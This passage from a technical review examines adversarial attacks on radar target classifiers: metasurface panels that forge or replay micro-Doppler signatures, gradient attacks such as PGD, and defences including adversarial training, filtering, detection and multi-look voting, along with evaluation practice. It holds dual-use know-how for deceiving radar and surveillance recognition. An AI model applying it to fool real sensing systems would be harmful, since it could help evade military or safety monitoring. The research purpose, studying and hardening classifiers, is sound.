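They tested the panel against a filter, not a trained classifier, and it might not help much against a micro-Doppler classifier. A rigid plate has a single Doppler shift, but a drone's rotors add a pattern around the shift of its body. If a panel covered only the body, the filter would remove the body's echo and leave the rotor lines, which would stand out more. If the panel could somehow act on the entire echo, it would shift the whole pattern without changing its shape. Kozlov and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment in which Liu and co-workers cancelled a micro-Doppler shift, but a drone with several rotors turning at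 slightly different speeds would need a separate correction for each rotor.

### Surfaces that generate a chosen signature

To imitate a moving limb, the panel has to vary its frequency shift over time. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Radar Micro‐Doppler Signature Generation Based on Time‐Domain Digital Coding Metasurface*, do this by changing the rate at which the reflected phase advances. They build the shift from sine waves:

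$$f(t) = f_0 + \sum_i A_i \sin(\omega_i t + \varphi_i)$$

Here $f_0$ represents the target's overall motion, and each sine wave represents a movement of one of its parts. Their first demonstration followed the calculated curves well, but its values did not match any real target. The frequency varied by up to 3 MHz, which at their 4.25 GHz carrier would mean parts moving at more than 100 km/s.

They then used the metasurface to imitate human movements, this time testing the signals on a trained classifier. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on spectrograms of clapping, waving, walking and running recorded with a real radar. It classified all the genuine test recordings correctly. On signals from the metasurface, its average precision across the four actions was 90% and its average recall was 87%.

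This is good evidence that a network trained only on genuine echoes can accept artificial ones. But the four actions are easy to separate, and the network had to assign every signal to one of them. The formula also gives only one frequency at a time, whereas a walker's torso, arms and legs produce several at once. The network may therefore have relied mainly on coarse features such as width and repetition rate. Wang and colleagues wanted a cheap way to produce training data, not a means of deception. In their setup, a signal generator illuminated the panel with a steady tone while a separate receiver recorded the result.

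Dong, Feng and colleagues later used a metasurface panel to imitate the signature of a helicopter with two rotors. In *Metasurface-Enabled Superheterodyne Transmitter With Decoupled Harmonic-Free Signal Generation and Precoding* (2025), they applied an inverse Fourier transform to the helicopter's spectrogram and used the resulting waveform to control the strength of the panel's reflection. An earlier account of the work, *Metasurface-Enabled Superheterodyne Transmitter for Arbitrary-Order Modulation with Spatially Isotropic Symbol Distribution* (2025), also shows the signature of an ordinary helicopter.

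Dong and colleagues' main advance is to separate creating the signal from steering the reflected beam. On most such panels, the same settings do both, so radars in different places would receive different spectrograms, which could reveal the forgery. In their design, the strength of the reflection carries the signal and its phase steers the beam, so the signature should look the same from every direction.

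The helicopter signatures were judged by comparing spectrograms, and no classifier was tested. Varying only the strength of a reflection also produces the signal twice, once above the radar's frequency and once below it in mirror image. A helicopter's roughly symmetrical pattern would conceal this fairly well, but an imitation of someone walking towards the radar would also show a second person walking away.

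Indoor systems that detect people from radio signals have faced a cruder version of this attack. RISiren (2024) switches a panel between only two states to create the Doppler shifts of a human activity. *The Battle of Metasurfaces* (2025) reproduces the attack. With nothing moving in the room, the false spectrograms closely matched those of two real activities. A second panel near the receiver then suppressed the false signature. The evidence for both the attack and the defence again consisted of spectrograms.

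RISiren leaves a trace in the raw signal. Kortz and colleagues found a rectangular pattern there, because the received strength jumps between two values as the panel flips, whereas a real person causes gradual changes. A defender can therefore detect the attack by checking the signal before computing the spectrogram.

### Replaying recorded movements

Kortz and colleagues' own attack avoids the jumps by reproducing the raw signal from a recording of the genuine event. Their panel has 256 two-state elements and so about $10^{77}$ possible settings, too many to try them all. They trained a neural network to predict how any setting would change the received signal, then followed its gradient to a good setting for each moment of the recording. The method resembles a surrogate attack, except that the surrogate models the radio path instead of the victim's classifier.

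In the laboratory, where the attacker could measure the path directly, the copies closely matched the original signal. For a single pair of antennas at a single frequency, the error energy was about 36 to 37 dB below the signal, while two measurements of the same unchanging scene differed by 41 dB below the signal. Matching was harder when one setting had to satisfy many measurements at once. With 16 antenna pairs across a 160 MHz band, the error for clapping rose to 27 dB below the signal, large enough for a careful receiver to notice.

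The classifier test was more restrictive because the attacker had no access to the victim's receiver. It used two ordinary Wi-Fi devices and five activities: clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. The attacker placed an antenna in the same room, in the mirror-image position of the victim's antenna, recorded the activities there, and replayed them through the panel with the beam directions reversed. As mentioned earlier, the attack succeeded 58% of the time against a network trained only on genuine recordings. When the experimenters shuffled the replayed samples in time, the rate fell to 19%, close to the 20% expected by chance, so the attack's success depended on the pattern of movement.

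The attacker who practised on a replica had a lower rate, 34%, mainly because the classifier recognised only 47% of that attacker's genuine recordings, compared with 91% of those made with the extra antenna, rather than because of the panel. People do not perform an activity the same way twice, and the network had learned from only 20 recordings of each activity. These results also varied between repetitions of the test, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for the 58% figure and 13 for the 34%.

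In both cases, the wrong predictions were mostly clapping and walking. Replay errors vary between Wi-Fi packets and spread noise over the whole spectrogram. This noise hides slow activities such as sitting down and makes the rest look more energetic.

### From a static room to a long-range radar

These tests attacked Wi-Fi sensing in a room where nothing else moved. Nearly every condition would be different for a radar tracking an aircraft or a drone many kilometres away.

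The attacker would lose most of the information about the receiver, because they can't put an antenna next to a hostile radar or see how a panel's settings affect the radar's measurements. But the path to a target in open sky is much simpler than the reflections in a room, so the attacker may need to learn less.

The target's own echo would be a bigger problem. In the room, the panel added a false movement to a still scene. A flying drone's rotors would still produce their own lines in the spectrogram beside any false ones. The attacker would have to hide the real lines, overpower them or choose a false signature that could plausibly include them.

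Fine range resolution would expose some imitations. The Wi-Fi signal was 20 MHz wide, which would give a radar range cells of 7.5 m, larger than many rooms. On the 400 MHz aircraft radar described earlier, the Doppler shifts from a helicopter rotor 15 m across would spread over about 40 cells, but those from a small panel that imitates only the spectrogram would all fall in one or two. Kortz and colleagues also recommend frequency hopping as a defence, because their panel works only in a limited band and the radar could hop outside it.

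Another of their experiments is closer to radar because the panel replaced an object instead of standing beside the receiver. They measured the reflections of three objects, set the panel to imitate each one, and recorded the results with seven neighbouring antennas. Each copied reflection was closer to its original than the reflections of the two most similar objects were to each other. This remained true as they moved the panel over a distance of 44 cm without changing its settings, so a copy can tolerate some movement. However, the objects had no moving parts, and the experiment did not use a classifier.

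## How robust the classifiers are and what improves them

A radar classifier can cope well with noise and still fail against a calculated perturbation. Noise and ordinary changes, such as a recording that starts slightly late, happen by chance, so the relevant measure is average accuracy over many of them. An attacker looks for the worst change within a size limit, and that change might almost never occur by chance.

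In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2022), Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues trained two convolutional networks to recognise human activities, adding noise as strong as the signal to the training inputs. The networks were 86% and 89% accurate on clean recordings, but both fell to 0% under a white-box PGD attack.

### Drones in noise

Recent drone classifiers stay fairly accurate in noise. Mustafa and colleagues added random noise to the raw signals from their drones, birds and reflectors before computing the spectrograms. The accuracy of their support vector machine fell from 91.6% on the original recordings to 89.1% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and 78.3% at −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the signal's power. The random forest was still 83.1% accurate at −10 dB. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so going from 10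 dB to −10 dB is like moving the drone 3.2 times as far away.

The Fourier transform explains part of this tolerance. With 256 samples, for instance, it raises a steady tone by 24 dB relative to the noise in the same frequency bin. An echo from a drone's body with a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB would stand 14 dB above the noise after the transform, but a rotor echo 15 to 20 dB weaker would still be 1 to 6 dB below the noise. At the lowest ratios, the classifiers may therefore be using something other than the rotor lines.

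The experiment was small, with about 95 spectrograms split into five groups for cross-validation, so one error changes a group's accuracy by about five percentage points. Mustafa and colleagues also appear to have trained and tested at the same noise level, which suits a radar whose noise level is known in advance. They found that random phase errors of 10 degrees had little effect, but these add only about as much noise as a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB, which is milder than any of the additive noise they tried.

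In *Tackling the Effect of Noise*, Agrebi, Neyt and Horlin (2025) fed raw radar signals to a recurrent network and simulated greater distances by adding noise. The network's F1 score, which falls with missed targets and false alarms, stayed above 0.9 over a broad range of signal-to-noise ratios. The type of noise also matters. In *Classification of Flying Drones Using Millimeter-Wave Radar*, Larrat and Sales (2025) compared four networks on two drones and a mechanical bird. A transformer did best overall but had trouble with Pareto noise, which is mostly weak with rare, very large spikes.

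According to Ahmad and colleagues, published results for drone classifiers often come from simulated or real measurements with a high signal-to-noise ratio, which makes it hard to judge how the classifiers would perform in operation. The newer noise tests partly fill that gap, but they do not show how a drone classifier would respond to a calculated perturbation.

### Time shifts and other ordinary changes

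Czerkawski and colleagues used a public set of 1,752 radar recordings of people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling. The networks received the real and imaginary parts of the short-time Fourier transform as two 128-by-128 images. To test time shifts, the researchers stretched each recording to 148 columns and kept a 128-column window starting up to 20 columns late. They scored each network on the worst of these shifts.

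The table gives the accuracy of both networks after four kinds of training, with either the transform or its cadence-velocity diagram (CVD) as input. "Attacked" means a 20-step white-box PGD attack that could change each value by up to 0.1.

| Network and training | Transform: clean | Shifted | Attacked | CVD: clean | Shifted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 86% | 76% | 0% | 88% | 85% | 58% |
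| A, with attacked examples | 79% | 58% | 20% | 87% | 83% | 81% |
| A, with shifted examples | 91% | 84% | 4% | 88% | 85% | 54% |
| A, with both | 90% | 81% | 32% | 87% | 83% | 81% |
| B, ordinary | 89% | 77% | 0% | 85% | 86% | 27% |
| B, with attacked examples | 84% | 78% | 40% | 87% | 86% | 80% |
| B, with shifted examples | 78% | 70% | 0% | 87% | 83% | 62% |
| B, with both | 84% | 74% | 35% | 88% | 86% | 81% |

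With ordinary training, time shifts lowered the networks' accuracy by 10 and 12 points. In one case, network A misclassified a recording of someone picking up an object as someone sitting down when it began 5, 9, 13 or 17 columns late, but not at the shifts in between. Nothing about the movement repeats every four columns, so the network must have been sensitive to the exact position of features in the picture. Training on shifted examples helped network A but made the smaller network B worse, even on clean recordings.

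Shifts in Doppler frequency did more damage. When Czerkawski and colleagues moved the signature of someone picking up an object away from zero Doppler, both networks became very confident that the person was walking. They had learned to recognise walking more by its average speed than by the pattern of limb movement, so they might miss someone walking on a treadmill. An adversary could also use such a shift for deception, by using a surface that steadily advances the phase of the whole echo, without having to compute a gradient.

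Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition*, tested a wider range of ordinary changes on the same indoor recordings and on 77 GHz recordings of people swimming, floating and struggling in water. (They describe the indoor recordings as ten seconds long. If Czerkawski and colleagues used whole recordings, 20 of 148 columns would be more than a second, not the 80 to 160 milliseconds implied by their paper.)

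There were nine changes, which the study calls corruptions. Three altered the Doppler axis by stretching it, shuffling neighbouring values or lowering the resolution. Four altered time by stretching it, dropping frames, using a different window or blanking out a stretch. The other two raised the background and added noise. Zhou and colleagues applied each at several strengths and compared a network's errors with those of a standard residual network, ResNet-18:

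$$\mathrm{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_l (1-\mathrm{Acc}_{i,l})}{\sum_l (1-\mathrm{Acc}^{\mathrm{base}}_{i,l})}$$

Here $i$ is the corruption and $l$ its strength. The mean over all nine is below 1 if the network makes fewer errors than the standard one.

The standard residual network was 95.8% accurate indoors and 88.7% in water. Two recurrent designs and a shallower convolutional network were less accurate and had higher mean corruption errors, from 1.06 to 1.61. But the residual network often responded to the background. When it recognised a floating person, for example, it seemed to use how much of the spectrogram was background. Adding an attention module, which gives some parts of the spectrogram more weight, made the network more accurate in water but less robust to a raised background. Higher accuracy on clean data can therefore come from cues that would be unreliable in a different scene.

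### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds the attacker to the training procedure. Ordinary training chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training minimises the loss that remains after an attacker has done their worst to each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

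Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of examples to approximate the allowed perturbations that maximize the loss, then updates the weights using the perturbed batch. With 20 PGD steps, each weight update needs about 20 extra gradient calculations. Some versions use a single FGSM step to save time, but the network may then resist only single-step attacks.

In the linear classifier from earlier sections, adversarial training can cut the attacker's largest possible shift from 0.16 to 0.08 by putting all the weight on 64 of the 256 cells. The classifier then ignores some cells that carry useful information, so its accuracy on clean profiles may fall.

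Concentrating the weights also creates a weakness. Five pulses that each add 0.2 to a well-chosen cell move the original classifier's score by 0.06 and the 64-cell version's by 0.125. Training against small changes in every cell can therefore make a classifier easier to fool with large changes in a few, which are the kind that Du and co-workers' jamming attack makes.

Some evidence from radar images suggests that protecting a network against one kind of perturbation may not protect it against another. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), a network trained against PGD failed to resist perturbations shaped like extra scattering centres. The paper proposes training on the worst such scattering centres instead. Gao and colleagues report that this works, but warn that adversarial training does not protect a network against attacks computed after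 the training. Jamming-aware networks have a similar limitation. The one in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* lost eight points when the jammer's settings changed.

In Czerkawski and colleagues' micro-Doppler experiment, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 20% for network A and 40% for network B, but both still misclassified most attacked recordings. It lowered accuracy on clean recordings by 7 percentage points for A and 5 for B, and network A's accuracy under time shifts fell from 76% to 58%. When the training also included shifted examples, network A's accuracy under attack was 32%, and it was more accurate than the ordinarily trained version on clean and shifted recordings.

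Transfer attacks were weaker. Perturbations computed on one ordinary network reduced the other's accuracy to about 40%. The networks trained on both attacked and shifted examples were still 86% and 80% accurate against those perturbations. But their accuracy fell as low as 69% and 64% when the perturbations came from a surrogate that was also adversarially trained. Testing a defended network only with perturbations from an undefended surrogate would therefore have made it look more robust than it was.

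Even these results may overstate how well a real attacker would do, because both networks were trained on the same recordings. The GAC-Attack transfer results described earlier have the same limitation.

Adversarial training can also help with ordinary changes. Zhou and colleagues compared it with two sets of random alterations to the training data. The first, from photography, varied the brightness, contrast, framing and sharpness. The second, from speech recognition, warped the time axis or blanked out strips of time and frequency.

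| Version of ResNet-18 | Accuracy indoors | Accuracy in water | Corruption error indoors | Corruption error in water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.8% | 88.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 94.8% | 87.2% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Photographic alterations | 96.9% | 87.5% | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Speech alterations | 95.8% | 90.9% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| All three | 93.8% | 88.4% | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Cadence-velocity diagram | 93.5% | 78.5% | 1.30 | 1.71 |

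Adversarial training reduced errors by about a quarter but lowered clean accuracy by one to two points. The indoor scores are all consistent with a test set of 384 recordings, and if that is its size, the indoor drop amounts to only four recordings.

The speech alterations did slightly better, but some of them closely resemble the test corruptions. A network trained on spectrograms with blanked-out strips of time has an advantage when the test does the same, and its errors on that corruption fell by 82% in water. Adversarial perturbations don't resemble any of the nine corruptions, so the improvement they bring is better evidence of general robustness. Combining all three methods gave the best result in water but not indoors.

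Zhou and colleagues did not attack the networks they trained this way, so their study does not show how much the training protected against calculated perturbations.

The evidence on range profiles is less detailed. *A Contrastive-Based Adversarial Training Algorithm for HRRP Target Recognition* adds a loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of profiles from the same target and pushes apart those from different targets. A perturbation should then have to move a profile's representation further to change its class. The paper's abstract reports better protection than ordinary adversarial training but gives no figures.

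### Does the cadence-velocity diagram resist attack?

The cadence-velocity diagram looks like the best defence in Czerkawski and colleagues' table. Without special training, networks A and B were 58% and 27% accurate under attack, compared with 0% for the same networks on the original transform. With adversarial training they reached 80% or more, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean recordings. Czerkawski and colleagues suggest that discarding the phase makes the network learn more robust features.

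The result depends on where the attacker was allowed to make changes, and the paper does not specify this. The attacker might have changed the diagram itself, or the transform from which the software computes the diagram. Nothing prevents an attacker from working through the extra step. For a spectrogram with real values $S(f,k)$, the diagram is the magnitude of a sum $Z = \sum_k S(f,k)\,e^{-j2\pi\varepsilon k/K}$, and its gradient is simply

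$$\frac{\partial |Z|}{\partial S(f,k)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\varepsilon k}{K} + \arg Z\right)$$

An attacker can multiply this by the network's own gradient and run PGD as usual.

The choice also changes what a limit of 0.1 means. If the software does not rescale the diagram, an attacker who changes each of the spectrogram's 128 columns by 0.1 can change a value in the diagram by up to 12.8 at zero cadence and by about 8 at most other cadences. An attacker who may only change the diagram directly is limited to 0.1, which would also be a much smaller relative change because the diagram's values are larger than the spectrogram's. Part of the apparent resistance could then come from the tighter limit.

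One result suggests that the white-box attack was not finding the worst perturbations. After adversarial training, network B was 80% accurate under the white-box attack on its cadence-velocity diagrams, but perturbations computed on network A, without any knowledge of B, reduced B's accuracy to 78%. The difference is small, but an attacker who knows the network exactly should do at least as well as one who does not. The diagram may still offer some protection, but measuring how much would require an attack on the raw signal that includes both Fourier transforms.

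Zhou and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. The diagram reduced errors from noise and a raised background indoors, but increased errors from most changes in timing. In the water recordings, it more than tripled the errors from stretching or compressing time. Those recordings often contain only part of a swimming stroke, which makes a diagram of how often movements recur of little use.

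### Filtering the input and detecting alterations

A filter tries to remove the perturbation before it reaches the classifier. One simple filter, the soft threshold, reduces every value by a fixed amount $\tau$ and sets anything smaller to zero:

$$x' = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max(|x|-\tau,\,0)$$

Yin, Sheng and Jiang (2024), in *Radar air target recognition based on deep residual shrinkage network*, built such thresholds into a range-profile network to suppress noise. Applied directly to a profile, a threshold just above 0.01 would erase a perturbation of 0.01 from the empty cells. In the linear example with an An-26, this would reduce the shift in the score from 0.10 to 0.04. But it would leave the changes in the aircraft's cells almost intact, because those cells are well above the threshold. An attacker who knew about the filter would put all the changes in the aircraft's cells.

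Another kind of filter is a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds a cleaned version of it. The difference between the two can also help detect attacks, since an altered input may be harder to rebuild. *Adversarial Example Detection and Restoration Defensive Framework for Signal Intelligent Recognition Networks* uses autoencoders for both purposes.

Shen and colleagues combined these methods to defend a lightweight convolutional network that classifies range profiles, and tested it against the FGSM, PGD and transfer attacks mentioned earlier. They used fast adversarial training, a denoising autoencoder in front of the classifier, and a check for anomalies after it. With all three, the attack success rate fell to 9.2%. Accuracy on clean profiles dropped by 2.1 percentage points, and classification took less than 20% longer.

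This is the most complete test of a defence on measured range profiles, but its abstract gives no attack success rate for the undefended network, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The abstract also gives a single rate for three attacks of very different strength. The result would be most convincing if it held against PGD computed through the autoencoder and the anomaly check together. A low success rate would be much easier to achieve if the attacker computed the perturbations for the classifier alone.

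Most of the detection work that Gao and colleagues review concerns radar images. In *A Two-Step Adversarial Sample Detection Technique for SAR Image Classification*, for instance, Wang, Zhang and Chen start from differences in frequency content between altered and genuine images, which may not carry over to range profiles or spectrograms. Gao and colleagues also describe experiments in which detectors became less reliable as the perturbations got smaller, and note that detectors cannot easily distinguish an attack from a genuine target of an unfamiliar type.

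False alarms are a practical obstacle to detecting attacks. The busiest of the six Gamekeeper sites described earlier had about 11,200 tracks an hour. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, operators would get about 112 false warnings an hour, and hardly any of the flagged tracks would be attacks. Even a correct warning doesn't identify the target, so an attacker who only wants to avoid recognition may still succeed.

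### Agreement across looks or radars

A radar normally observes a target many times, so it can combine several classifications instead of relying on one. Ahmad and colleagues describe drone classifiers that take input from several scans, and radar systems with receivers in several places. Both were designed to improve recognition, but they could also make an attack harder.

When a radar decides between "drone" and "bird" by majority vote over nine looks, an attack that succeeds on 30% of looks, independently each time, changes the decision only about 10% of the time. An attack that succeeds on 70% of looks changes it about 90% of the time. Voting therefore reduces the success rate of attacks that work on fewer than half of looks, but raises it for attacks that work on more than half.

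The difficult assumption is that errors are independent between looks. A perturbation fitted to the phases of one echo loses its effect once the target has turned slightly, which took about 0.7 seconds in the earlier example of a crossing aircraft. The attacker would need a new perturbation for each look if the looks were further apart than that, but looks a few milliseconds apart would mostly repeat the same error. A universal perturbation is more dangerous, because if the classifier makes the same mistake on every profile, more looks will not correct it.

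A second radar elsewhere would receive echoes from different scattering centres, and an added echo would have a different phase relative to each of them. In Kim and colleagues' simulation of radio communications, a perturbation corrected for one receiver did not fool another in a different place. This is encouraging, but the task was to classify types of radio signal rather than targets. A proper test on radar echoes would let the attacker optimise one signal against both receivers.

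Combining different kinds of evidence may help more than adding more of the same kind. A drone whose micro-Doppler signature passes for a bird's still has to fly like a bird to fool a classifier that also uses its speed, height and path. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that drones and birds overlap considerably in these respects.

### What a sound evaluation needs

Training and test data should come from separate recordings, because overlap can make clean accuracy look much too high, as Yang and Yang's gait experiments showed. Mustafa and colleagues kept all parts of one measurement on the same side of the split. Czerkawski and colleagues split their recordings so that each activity had the same share in training and testing, but they do not mention separating the people. If the same volunteer appears in both sets, a network can learn how that person sits down, and its test accuracy is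 then a weaker guide to how well it would work on strangers. For aircraft, the equivalent of separating people would be to test on another aircraft of the same type.

The attacker should know about the defence and try to defeat it. If the software filters or transforms the input, the gradient has to pass through those steps. If it makes random changes, the attacker should average over them, as in expectation over transformation. And if a detector assigns each input a suspicion score $D$, the attacker should try to fool the classifier without raising that score:

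$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) - c\,D(x+\delta)$$

The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. Experimenters should try several values, because the attack triggers the detector if $c$ is too small and fails to change the classification if $c$ is too large.

Simple checks can reveal a weak attack. PGD should reduce accuracy at least as much as FGSM, and a white-box attack at least as much as a transferred one. More steps or a larger perturbation limit should not make the attack less successful. If the limit is large enough, the attacker could replace the input with that of another target, so accuracy should eventually fall to zero. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack has probably failed for some technical reason.

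The size of the perturbation should be relative to the echo:

$$10\log_{10}\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{\|x\|_2^2}$$

Both terms should refer to the complex signal at the receiver, before normalisation. For a range profile, stating the largest change in any cell also helps.

Czerkawski et al. and Zhou et al. both used a limit of 0.1, but the effect of that limit depends on how the data are scaled. On a grey scale from 0 to 1 that spans 80 dB, it allows a change of 8 dB in every pixel, which could let an attacker redraw faint parts of the spectrogram. On data scaled to a standard deviation of 1, changing every value by 0.1 adds a perturbation 20 dB below the data's own variation, which might be hard to see.

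Results at several sizes are more useful than a single figure, and they need error margins. Czerkawski and colleagues tested on a quarter of 1,752 recordings, or 438, so an accuracy of 35% has a margin of about 4.5 points either way. The difference between 32% for network A and 35% for network B after combined training could easily be chance. The difference between 20% and 40% after adversarial training alone is too large to be explained by sampling error, although another training run might still give different scores.
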